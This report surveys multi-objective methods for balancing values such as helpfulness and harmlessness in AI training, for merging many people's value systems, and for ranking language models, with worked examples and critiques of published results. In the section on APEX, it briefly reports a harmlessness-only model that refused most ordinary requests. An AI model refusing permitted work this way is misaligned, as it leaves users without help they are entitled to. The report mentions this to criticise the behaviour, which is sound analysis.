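With both weights at 1, the rate is multiplied by e, about 2.7, for every μ points by which the harmlessness shortfall exceeds the helpfulness shortfall. At μ = 10, a point of harmlessness is worth 33 points of helpfulness at A, 1.2 at B and 0.05 at C. Raising the harmlessness ideal from 100 to 110 at the same μ would multiply all three rates by 2.7, so choosing the ideal also sets priorities between the two values. This influence fades as μ grows.

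Lin and colleagues prove that the best solution under the smoothed distance is Pareto-optimal whenever all the weights are positive. Every reward affects the smoothed distance, which prevents the ties that occur with the ordinary Chebyshev distance. They also prove that, under mild conditions and with a small enough μ, some choice of weights reaches each Pareto-optimal solution. For convex problems, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best value grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the ordinary Chebyshev distance. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the evidence for smoothing there has to come from experiments.

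A smooth Chebyshev objective still sets no minimum score. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one by applying the objective only to policies that meet a set of safety constraints. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means choosing words. Adjusting the weights can still reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off among the policies that meet the constraints. This theoretical result suits a developer who considers some level of harm unacceptable and wants to balance values only among policies that avoid it.

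### Tests on language models

Lu and Jiang trained small language models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared nine ways of combining them. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, both smooth Chebyshev training and the weighted sum made answers shorter and clearer but lowered accuracy from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B, smooth Chebyshev training improved all three rewards, while the weighted sum again lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell on every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B.

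Smooth Chebyshev helped on one small model but did not prevent the problem on another. The mathematics question above shows one way it can fail. With every weight at 1 and μ = 0.1, the long correct answer is closer to the ideal, at a distance of 0.90 versus 1.00 for the short wrong answer. Raising μ to 1 makes the short wrong answer closer, at 1.57 versus 1.66. Even with a small μ, the formula protects accuracy only when accuracy has the largest weighted shortfall, and whether it does depends on the ideal, the scale and the weights.

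Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, keeps the weighted sum but raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a set level. On the MATH-500 test, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with a fixed weighted sum. Accuracy with COVER still ended 0.101 below its peak, compared with 0.149 for the fixed weighted sum. Tracking how each reward responds to training may therefore help more than improving the distance formula.

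PAMA, another of the nine methods, failed to learn on either small model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), which introduced PAMA, had reported success on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Results in this field can depend heavily on the model and the rewards, so a method's first paper is weak evidence of how well it will work with different ones.

### Tests on robots, images and proteins

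Most of the evidence for smooth Chebyshev training comes from systems other than language models. Lin and colleagues trained one network to label objects in photographs of rooms, estimate depth and predict the directions of surfaces. Its average performance was 8.5 percent better than that of separate networks for each task when trained with the smooth version, 0.9 percent better with equal weights, and 5.7 percent worse with the ordinary Chebyshev distance. They also varied μ on five engineering design problems and found that no value was best for all of them.

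Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, present PASTA, a system that adjusts μ during training. It starts with a large μ and gradually lowers it. If too many pairs of objectives have conflicting gradients, it raises μ again until the conflict subsides. In the main test, a wheeled robot searched an area for objects while trying to cover the ground and stay out of a designated zone.

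*Hypervolume* is the volume of the region of score space that a method's results match or beat, counted from a poor reference point. PASTA's hypervolume was 0.291, compared with 0.199 for the weighted sum and 0.122 for the ordinary Chebyshev distance. PASTA also had the highest average for each of the eight sets of weights tested.

The adaptive part explains little of this gain. With μ fixed at 5 and the rest of PASTA unchanged, the hypervolume was 0.290, and without the conflict signal it was 0.295. But when Murillo-González and colleagues removed *gradient projection*, which cuts out the part of one objective's gradient that opposes another's, the hypervolume fell to 0.187, below the weighted sum's. A fixed μ of 5 is very close to a weighted sum. PASTA scales each return to between 0 and 1, so the formula's multipliers for three equally weighted objectives can differ by at most 7 percent.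 The experiment supports gradient projection much more clearly than it supports measuring distance from an ideal.

Murillo-González and colleagues set the ideal just beyond the top of the scale and took the ends of the scale from the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training. They tested other ideals as well as other weights, which few papers do. Their printed formula for the multipliers needs care in reuse because it leaves out the factor w_i. Without that factor, the stated weights lose all their effect on the multipliers when μ is very large.

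*Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) uses the objective for *offline* training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples instead of new answers. Its method, STOMP, extends direct preference optimization, a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model. In tests on three language models that write protein sequences, with three sets of laboratory measurements, STOMP reached the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings.

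Bhatnagar and colleagues also suggest using STOMP to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in chatbots, but the tests they report are on proteins. STOMP standardizes each reward by its distribution in the dataset, so whoever assembles the dataset sets the scale. As in GDPO, small differences in a reward that barely varies in the dataset can count as large ones. A high hypervolume shows that a method offers good trade-offs across the range, but not that any of them is the one a developer should want.

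### Aiming at a set instead of a point

Xiong and Singh replace the ideal point with a *target set*, which contains every combination of rewards that would be good enough. They define it with a power mean:

$$W = \left\{\, r \;:\; r_i \ge 0,\ \left(\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q} \ge c \,\right\}, \qquad q \le 1$$

The weights add up to 1, and c is the required level. The *welfare exponent* q sets how much a high reward can make up for a low one. At q = 1 the power mean is the weighted average, and at q = minus infinity it is the lowest reward. Xiong and Singh write this exponent as p, but in this report p is the distance exponent, which applies to shortfalls rather than rewards. Their method uses the straight-line distance to the target set (p = 2), whatever the value of q.

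The shape of the target set can change which model is nearest. If the target is an average of at least 80, the distances are 3.5 for A, 7.1 for B and 4.2 for C, so A is nearest. If the target is at least 75 on both objectives, the distances are 15, 1 and 13, so B is nearest. As in goal programming, all models inside the set have a distance of zero, even if one is better than another on every objective. Xiong and Singh show that minimizing the distance is equivalent to maximizing the power mean when c is the highest level that any model can reach, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

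Power means also need a meaningful zero, which learned rewards lack. With equal weights and q = 0.5, the power means of A, B and C are 76.5, 75.0 and 76.3, so A ranks highest. If the developer subtracts 50 from every score, the means become 24.4, 25.0 and 24.7, and B ranks highest. For their theory, Xiong and Singh fix the zero by assuming that a known baseline policy has the same average reward on every objective, but this treats the baseline as equally good on every value.

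### Turning the target into weighted sums

The power mean is hard to train on directly, so Xiong and Singh reach the target set through a series of weighted sums:

1. Start with some weights and find the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards.
2. Average the rewards of all the policies found so far.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to that average. This step is the *projection*.
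4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next set of weights, and repeat.

If the average is short only on harmlessness, the next round puts all its weight on harmlessness. Because the target set is convex, a policy that does as well as possible in that direction moves the average toward the set. The theoretical version returns a random mixture of all the policies, and the part of its error that comes from stopping after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

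Suppose only the three invented models are available and the target is at least 77 on both objectives. The first round, with equal weights, selects A at (95, 60). The average is 17 points short on harmlessness, so the second round selects C, which brings the average to (78.5, 76). The third round selects C again, and the fourth selects A because average helpfulness has fallen below 77. After eleven rounds, the method has selected A five times and C six times, and the average is (77.0, 77.5), which is inside the target set.

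B never appears, because every round solves a weighted sum. The final mixture is balanced only on average, and a user may still get an answer as harmful as A's. Choosing a low q to prevent lopsided answers would therefore not work in this version.

Training a new model in each round would be expensive, so the practical version trains one specialist per objective and combines them as it generates text. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from a starting model π_ref, the best policy for a reward R is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). A weighted sum of rewards in the exponent therefore becomes a product of the specialists' probabilities:

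$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π_i the specialist for objective i. This combination method, called MOD, already existed. Xiong and Singh run it repeatedly with different weights, averaging the weights rather than the rewards from round to round. Every model that the practical version produces is therefore one that MOD could produce given those weights. The method in effect searches for weights that meet a nonlinear target, which is useful, but it is limited to trade-offs that a weighted combination can reach.

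Xiong and Singh call their method MOPO. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method based on constrained optimization.

### The Llama 2 tests

Xiong and Singh tested the practical version on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They trained specialists for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour with three ready-made reward models, ran seven rounds, and estimated average rewards from 100 training samples. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with q = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the distances to the target set were as follows, where lower is better:

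| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Direct training | MOD | Averaged parameters | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.229 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.459 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.314 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.004 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.067 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.526 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 0.184 |

Averaging the specialists' parameters and combining them with MOD are both linear methods. Direct training uses the power mean itself as the reward.

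The projection method comes nearest to the target set in every row, but distance to that set is the quantity it minimizes. The linear methods used the stated weights, with no search for weights that would bring them closer. A fairer comparison would have given MOD as many attempts as the projection method. The direct method was also at a disadvantage because a power mean can't handle negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero. They suggest this as a reason for its poor results, since a reward stuck at zero gives training no direction. Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which determines how often this happens.

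The advantage is smaller for harmlessness and humour, where c was 1.3. The projection method and MOD came within 0.006 of each other at three of the five settings, and MOD was slightly nearer the target at one of those three. At equal weights the distances were 0.720 and 0.723. No method could reach the target in this test, so even the best result only came close to it, by a standard that Xiong and Singh chose.

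For q = minus infinity, they compared the method with *max-min training*, which tries to raise the lowest reward directly:

| Objectives | Projection | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | (1.097, 1.297) | (1.530, 1.146) |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | (0.034, 0.497) | (−0.135, 0.393) |

The projection method did better than max-min training on harmlessness and helpfulness. On harmlessness and humour, max-min training had the higher minimum reward (1.146 against 1.097) and came closer to the target point of 1.5 on both rewards (a distance of 0.35 against 0.45). Xiong and Singh nevertheless describe their projection method's results as better overall.

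Their theory allows for such results when the target is badly placed. With two objectives, it guarantees that the lowest reward falls short of the best attainable minimum by at most 2.41 times the gap between c and that minimum. If the best attainable minimum were 1.2 and the developer set c to 1.5, the guaranteed lowest reward would be only 0.48.

A further test had two groups with different target sets, and the method aimed for their overlap. A variant of max-min training came closer to it than the method did in three of the ten comparisons, two of them on harmlessness and humour. The five comparisons on harmlessness and helpfulness don't really test agreement between groups, because the second group asked only that no reward be negative, and the first group's set already excluded negative rewards. The overlap was therefore the first group's set, which explains why the distances almost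 exactly repeat the single-group results.

Xiong and Singh chose q and c themselves. In the single-group tests, they used one value of c for each pair of objectives at each q. The scale came from the reward models. They varied only the weights, so the tests don't show how the results would change if someone moved a reward's zero, rescaled it or asked for a higher level. The scores also don't show whether people preferred the answers.

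### Setting the ideal from specialist models

*APEX* (2026) uses an ideal point to adjust the weights during training. It trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four rewards: legible text, human preference, freedom from distortion, and beauty. Like GDPO, APEX first computes a separate z-score for each reward. It then gives each reward a priority, the product of three factors: the size of its gradient relative to the others, how little it conflicts with them, and its *progress need*:

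$$\text{need}_i = 1 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{z_i - r_i}{z_i}\right)$$

The need is 1 for a reward at or above its ideal and about 2 for a reward at zero. A softmax converts the priorities into positive weights that add up to 1.

Two of the ideals came from specialist models. One trained only on text reached 0.92, and one trained only on human preference reached about 0.90 after scaling. The other two ideals, 0.86 for freedom from distortion and 0.62 for beauty, were estimates. The choice of ideals affects what training emphasizes. On the untrained model's test scores, text has the highest need, at 1.36, and beauty has 1.13. If the developers had used the top of each scale as the ideal, beauty would have had the highest need, at 1.46, compared with 1.41 for text.

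The choice of ideal has only a small effect on the weights. If all four gradients were the same size and none conflicted, the published ideals would give text 26.3 percent of the weight and beauty 24.8 percent, while ideals at the top of each scale would give them 25.6 and 26.0 percent. Removing progress need lowered hypervolume by 10.3 percent in the paper's test, slightly less than removing either of the other factors.

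APEX and a weighted sum with fixed, equal weights gave these results:

| Reward | Untrained | Fixed weights | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Human preference | 21.72 | 22.62 | 23.03 |
| Freedom from distortion | 4.07 | 4.24 | 4.42 |
| Beauty | 5.39 | 5.51 | 5.92 |

APEX gave up some legibility for gains on the other three rewards. The paper reports a hypervolume 10.9 times that of fixed weights, but hypervolume multiplies the improvements over the untrained model on all four rewards, so modest differences compound. With a lower reference point and ten checkpoints from each training run, the ratio was 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run.

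APEX scores 4.42 out of 5 for freedom from distortion, or 0.88 on the scaled measure, which is above the supposed ideal of 0.86. Once a reward passes its ideal, progress need stops favouring it, even if it could still improve. The paper doesn't test other ideals, and users can't state their own priorities because APEX computes all the weights.

A chatbot developer who copied this approach would have to decide whether a specialist's score is worth aiming for. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, the model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score. If its harmlessness score became the ideal, the formula would penalize a new model for lacking the harmlessness that this one gained by refusing ordinary requests.

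## Merging many people's value systems

A model that serves a whole town or continent has users who disagree about which values matter most and which actions serve them. Ideal-point methods can merge these users' views by putting each person's view in place of the ideal and finding the shared view nearest to all of them. The exponent p sets how much a large disagreement counts compared with a small one.

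Suppose that five users of the three invented models say how much of the weight harmlessness should get. Their answers are 30, 40, 45, 50 and 95 percent. The developer merges the answers and then picks a model by weighted sum:

| Exponent | Merged weight on harmlessness | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 45% | A |
| p = 2 (mean) | 52% | C |
| p = infinity (midpoint) | 62.5% | C |

At p = 1, raising the merged weight by one point moves it one point closer to everyone above it and one point further from everyone below it. Total disagreement is therefore smallest at the median, where equal numbers of people are on each side. At p = 2, each person's pull on the merged weight grows in proportion to their distance from it, and the pulls cancel at the mean. At p = infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, so the result is halfway between the two most extreme users, and the other three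 have no influence.

Four of the five users would choose A for themselves, but one person's answer makes both the mean and the midpoint lead to C. The user who answered 30 could reverse this by exaggerating and answering 0, which would lower the mean to 46 and the midpoint to 47.5, so A would win under both. The median would stay at 45.

### Judgements and priorities

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to whole value systems, which they divide into two parts. The first part contains judgements of how far each action promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1, and the second contains the priorities among the values. People who share a value can still judge actions differently. For example, Western cultures treat wearing black at a funeral as a sign of respect, while Asian cultures may favour white.

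The method merges the two parts separately. If T_ij is person i's entry in cell j of a table and w_i is that person's influence, the shared entries T_j are the ones that minimize

$$U_p = \left(\sum_i w_i \sum_j \lvert T_{ij} - T_j\rvert^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

González-Pachón and Romero proposed this distance function but could compute the result only at p = 1 and p = infinity. Lera-Leri and colleagues recast the task as a standard regression problem, which an existing algorithm solves for any p in between. In 2024, they extended the method to rankings and tried it on a survey of Dutch residents.

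### The Dutch energy survey

In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and to explain their choices. The survey's designers found five values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Siebert and colleagues developed a method to infer each resident's ranking of these values from the points and the written reasons. For example, if someone gave four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points and cost-effectiveness was relevant to all four, that value scored 100.

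Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the rankings of 795 people, all with equal influence. The shared positions, where 1 is the top, were:

| Value | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

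Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first at p = 1. Cost-effectiveness leads alone from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at infinity. We can learn almost nothing about this particular town from the five-way tie, because among 795 people almost any value will have someone who ranks it first and someone who ranks it last, which places it third, the midpoint between first and fifth.

The judgements came out worse. Each person's table has a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 elsewhere. If a share s of people have a 1 in some cell, setting the slope of the distance to zero gives the merged entry x for any p above 1:

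$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

At p = 2, each entry in the shared table is the share of people who made that link. The most common link, at 45.2 percent, was between leadership and the policy in which the municipality takes the lead. The next, at 39.6 percent, was between self-determination and the policy in which residents generate their own energy. No link had a majority, so every entry is 0 at p = 1. At p = infinity, every entry is 0.5 because at least one person made each link and at least one did not.

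Neither extreme table helps choose a policy, because all six policies look the same in each. Large finite exponents cause nearly the same problem. At p = 10, the formula gives 0.49 for the link that 45 percent of people made and 0.35 for the link between leadership and becoming a major national energy supplier, which about three people made.

The table at p = 2 is more informative. Adding up each policy's column puts the municipality's plan first, residents' own generation second and large-scale generation at a few sites third. Those three policies also received the most points, in the same order. (This is a weak check, because people gave reasons only for policies to which they had given points.)

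### Religion in 34 countries

The other case, which both papers use, treats countries as the members of the group. It draws on the European Values Study, a large survey, and on two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who call religion important in their lives, from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. Above 0.5, the country counts as preferring religiosity. The merged preference was:

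| p | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the ranking reverses between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = 1, the result is the population-weighted median, which is apparently Austria's score. Germany, which scores 0.36, could become entirely irreligious without changing this result. At p = ∞, the weights have no effect, and the result of 0.580 is the midpoint between the scores of the Czech Republic and Georgia, which together have about 2 percent of the population.

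With equal weights, religiosity doesn't really win at p = 1, although Lera-Leri and colleagues report that it wins at every exponent. Seventeen countries lie below 0.5 and seventeen above. Any value from 0.48 to 0.51 minimizes the total disagreement, and 0.504 is just the one the software returned.

The flip also depends on treating countries as the units. The population-weighted mean of 0.495 implies that slightly under half of the people in these countries call religion important. If each person counted separately, as a 1 or a 0, the formula for yes-or-no entries would give a merged preference below 0.5 at every finite p and exactly 0.5 at infinity, so religiosity would never win. It wins at p = 3 because the method groups people by country and then gives extra weight to the countries furthest from the middle.

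For the judgements, Lera-Leri and colleagues used citizens' views on divorce and on same-sex couples as parents. They took religious people's answers as the judgement of religiosity and everyone else's as the judgement of permissiveness. This is a loose proxy, since a religious person can accept divorce without thinking that it promotes religion. They present the case as an illustration, not as a study of European values. With population weights, the merged view of same-sex parents among non-religious citizens fell from 0.187 at p = 1 to −0.077 at p = ∞, changing from approval to mild disapproval.

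At infinity, minimising the largest disagreement in the table fixes only the most disputed entry, so some of the other judgements are arbitrary. Non-religious views of same-sex parents run from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so the largest gap between the merged view and a country's view can't fall below about 0.78. Any merged view of divorce within that distance of every country's view is equally good, which for non-religious citizens allows anything from just below zero to about 0.32. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 for this entry and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, from the same countries.

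### When people mean different things by a value

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, object that Lera-Leri and colleagues made their method easy to compute but did not study its formal properties, so it is hard to tell where it would be useful. They accept that the method has some classic properties of voting rules in very special cases, but argue that value systems need new properties. Resistance to exaggeration seems a good candidate. In the five-user example, the median was the only one of the three rules that had it.

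Their other objection is that people can interpret the same value differently. Two people may both rank security as their most important value, but one thinks that widespread gun ownership promotes it while the other favours strict gun control. The merged system will still put security first, but its judgement of guns may match neither person's. A shorter version of the paper (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025, in *Finding Our Moral Values*) warns that such judgements "may not be shared by anybody".

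Merging the two parts separately can even reverse a decision on which everyone agrees. Suppose that two people are asked whether an AI assistant should scan messages for fraud:

| | Weight on safety | Weight on privacy | Effect on safety | Effect on privacy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.35 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.35 |
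| Merged | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both people favour scanning, each because it serves the value they care about most, but the merged value system ranks scanning below not scanning. With two people of equal influence, the merged result is the midpoint for every exponent p above 1, so changing p wouldn't help.

Abia and colleagues suggest several solutions. One is to merge a value only if people's judgements of it are similar enough, and otherwise leave it out. That avoids a meaningless average, but it could remove the value that people care about most. Another is to split the value, for example into public security and private security. The two sides would then disagree about priorities instead of meanings, a disagreement that a median or mean can represent. People could also deliberate first, though Abia and colleagues note that discussion is slow and can push a group toward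 more extreme positions.

The most promising suggestion is Abia and colleagues' *minimal decision divergence*, which looks for the shared value system whose decisions differ least from those of the individual systems. In the fraud example, such a system would have to approve the scanning. For the five users, it would have to choose A if each user's choice counts equally. Abia and colleagues have so far only proposed the principle, and they expect it to be practical mainly where there are few possible actions, since someone has to compare the decisions on each one.

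### Several agreements instead of one

A single shared value system may represent nobody when people form distinct camps. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, therefore let people settle into several groups. Each person has one tolerance for differences in judgements and another for differences in priorities. The method links two people if they differ on each by less than the smaller of their two tolerances for it. At every step, people move partway toward those they are linked to, but are also pulled back toward their original views. Links form or break as the differences shrink or grow past the tolerances. People who stay connected, directly or through others, end up with the same value system.

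Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 876 participants in the Dutch survey and on the European data. They set everyone's tolerance from the distances between all pairs of participants:

| Tolerance | Dutch groups | European groups |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not run |

The lower tolerances gave participants agreements closer to their own views. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues then used TOPSIS to rank the energy policies for each of the eight Dutch groups. The policy of becoming a national energy provider ranked first in one group and last in another, a conflict that a single consensus would hide. One of the two European groups contained mainly Western countries, and the other contained mainly Eastern countries, along with Italy and Portugal.

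The improvement in fit is partly automatic, because adding groups nearly always improves the fit, and 876 groups of one person would fit perfectly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also score the results on the same utility their method maximizes. At the lowest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many small ones, often with a single member, which are of little use to a government setting energy policy.

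The tests set tolerances from quartiles of the data instead of asking people, so they don't show how much people would really concede. The rule for links also compares people's current positions with each other, without checking how far the final agreement is from their original views. Suppose five people want harmlessness to have 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 percent of the weight, and each tolerates a difference of 16 points. Neighbours are only 15 points apart, so they can link, and all five could drift to 50. The first and last would then be 30 points from where they started, nearly twice their tolerance. The method is also meant for networks in which people share data only with neighbours, but the tests let everyone see everyone else.

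How the method weights people within a group may matter more. If person i gives a value the priority ω_i and an entry under that value the score x_i, their utility for a shared score x is

$$u_i(x) = -\left(\frac{x - x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$$

The denominator makes people more sensitive about the values they give high priority. Maximizing the sum of these utilities gives a weighted mean of the scores, in which person i has weight 1/(1 − ω_i)². A priority ω_i of 50 percent gives a weight of 4, and 90 percent gives 100.

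Georgia's 94 percent for religiosity gives it a weight of 278. If the religious group consists of the 17 countries where most people call religion important, Georgia has about half of the group's total weight in judgements under that value. The simple average of those countries' religious views on divorce is −0.16. The weighted mean is −0.36, and the published agreement is −0.37. A method designed to represent diverse societies has thus let one small country pull the judgements of a large group far toward its own. (The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of divorce and same-sex adoption to the religious group, but the country data point the other way, so it has probably swapped the two labels.)

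*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) also groups people but doesn't average opposed meanings. It assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in their priorities. The algorithm learns one set of judgements shared by everyone and a separate set of weights for each cluster of people. It scores a set of clusters by dividing the error in reproducing people's preferences by the difference between the two most similar clusters. This penalizes redundant groups, which the tolerance method doesn't do. The assumption is reasonable in fields such as medicine, an example from the paper, but it would fail for security and guns.

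### Are these rules utilitarian and egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = infinity egalitarian, after the principles of Bentham and Rawls that González-Pachón and Romero matched to these exponents. The labels fit if each person's distance from the consensus measures how badly that person does, but here it measures how much that person disagrees.

Even if disagreement does make people worse off, p = 1 is utilitarian only when harm rises linearly with distance. If harm rises with the square of the distance, minimizing total harm gives the mean. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use squared distances and maximize the sum of utilities, which is the standard utilitarian rule, yet they write that their solution could be considered egalitarian. Utilitarianism can therefore produce a median or a mean, and readers can't identify the principle from the exponent alone.

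A bigger problem with the egalitarian label is that the person whose views are furthest from everyone else's need not be badly off. Abia and colleagues recommend p = infinity for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, so that residents with limited mobility get more influence. But they also recommend p = 1 when a small group wants to sabotage the process. The formula can't distinguish these minorities because it uses only their distance from the rest. If residents with limited mobility have fairly ordinary values apart from wanting ramps, setting p = infinity may give the saboteurs more influence instead. Giving the residents who need ramps a larger weight at a finite p would be more direct.

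When p is infinite, Lera-Leri and colleagues minimize the largest gap in any single cell, which may not belong to the person who disagrees most overall. Someone 2 places away from the consensus on one value counts for more than someone 1.9 places away on all five. Abia and colleagues' version avoids this by first computing one distance for each person and then applying p across people.

In the Dutch judgements, setting p = ∞ made the consensus represent everyone equally, but badly. Each person was exactly 0.5 away from it in every cell, whereas the average gap at p = 1 was about 0.09. The largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, but the resulting table showed every policy serving every value equally, which is no use to a minority either. The trade-off was milder for the rankings, where the largest gap fell from 3 places to 2 and the average gap rose by up to 8 percent.

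For exponents in between, Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far each result lies from the two extremes and to label it utilitarian or egalitarian, whichever is nearer. The crossover was near p = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. In the 2022 paper, with population weights, p = 2.5 counted as egalitarian for judgements and slightly utilitarian for priorities. Because the same p can get different labels, the label isn't much of a guide, though the plot does show how sensitive a result is to p. Abia Alonso and colleagues list intermediate exponents as having "no risk" of bias. The European result at p = 3 is a counterexample, because religiosity wins although most people don't call religion important.

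"Median", "mean" and "midpoint" would be more accurate names. They also make it easier to see that someone has to choose between them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes aggregation as "another value-laden process" that can favour some stakeholders over others. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, would let the people concerned choose. They would ask each person how strongly they prefer utilitarian to egalitarian decisions, then turn the answers into a single exponent for merging the values.

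Letting people choose p takes the choice away from the designer, but merging their preferences about p also requires an exponent, so Trevorrow and Ajmeri merge them under many exponents and average the results. People may also answer strategically, since someone who expects to be in the majority has a reason to favour p = 1. And if the question uses the words "utilitarian" and "egalitarian", people may vote for helping the worst-off but get the midpoint between the two most extreme opinions.

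## Ranking and evaluating AI systems

Researchers have ranked AI systems with distance-based multi-criteria methods such as TOPSIS and VIKOR, but mainly on accuracy and reliability. When they score safety, fairness or ethics, they usually add up weighted scores despite the case for using distance, so a model can make up for weak safety with strength elsewhere.

*A Multi-Criteria Comparison of Large Language Model Powered Assistants in Pre-Research Studies* (Akin, Batur Sir et al., 2025) compared nine assistants on performance, user experience, technical constraints and ethical issues. Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o ranked highest by weighted sum. This method allows an assistant with ethical problems to rank first if it scores high enough on user experience.

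### RankLLM

In 2025, Xue, Zhao and colleagues, in *RankLLM*, used TOPSIS to rank six language models on sentiment analysis, which means judging how positive, neutral or negative a text is. They collected three sets of 1,000 tweets, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), offside in football and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and two graduate students labelled them. Each model answered ten times per tweet. Xue and colleagues tried a direct prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries to rank on six criteria:

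- **Deviation:** how far the answers are from the students' labels.
- **Compliance:** how often the answers follow the requested format.
- **Consistency:** how often the model repeats its most common answer.
- **Miscalibration:** how far its later answers drift from its first.
- **Robustness:** whether typing errors in the prompt lead to missing answers.
- **Stability:** how much its running time varies.

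Only deviation compares a model with the human labels. A model scores better on consistency and miscalibration when it repeats itself, whether or not it is right.

Xue and colleagues put the scores through min-max scaling across the entries and took the weights from entropy, so nobody had to say which criterion mattered most. They then repeated the exercise on a public dataset as a check. Some of the ranks were:

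| Model and prompt | AGI | Football | Politics | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-4, direct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

The paper describes the public results as similar and as evidence that the method is reliable, but the ranks don't support this. The rank correlations among the paper's own three datasets range from 0.82 to 0.89, while their correlations with the public dataset range from only 0.38 to 0.59. Most of that agreement with the public dataset comes from Baidu's ERNIE-Lite, which ranked last on every dataset and gave no useful output on the public data. Without ERNIE-Lite's two entries, the correlations with the public dataset are −0.07, 0.28 and 0.27.

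The likely cause is the treatment of criteria where less is better. Xue and colleagues subtract deviation from 1 but take reciprocals of miscalibration and stability. Suppose that four models' answers drift by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. Min-max scaling then gives:

| Drift | Scaled after subtraction | Scaled after reciprocals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

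With reciprocals, the second-best model looks almost as bad as the worst. Entropy weighting makes the problem worse because it favours criteria with unequal scores. In this example, the criterion's standard entropy weight, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, rises from 0.23 to 0.74. One model that repeats itself almost exactly can therefore stretch a criterion's scale and give that criterion most of the weight.

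The public dataset uses only three labels, which makes exact repetition easier. One criterion appears to dominate its closeness values, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.998, DeepSeek-V3 0.573 and every other entry less than 0.12.

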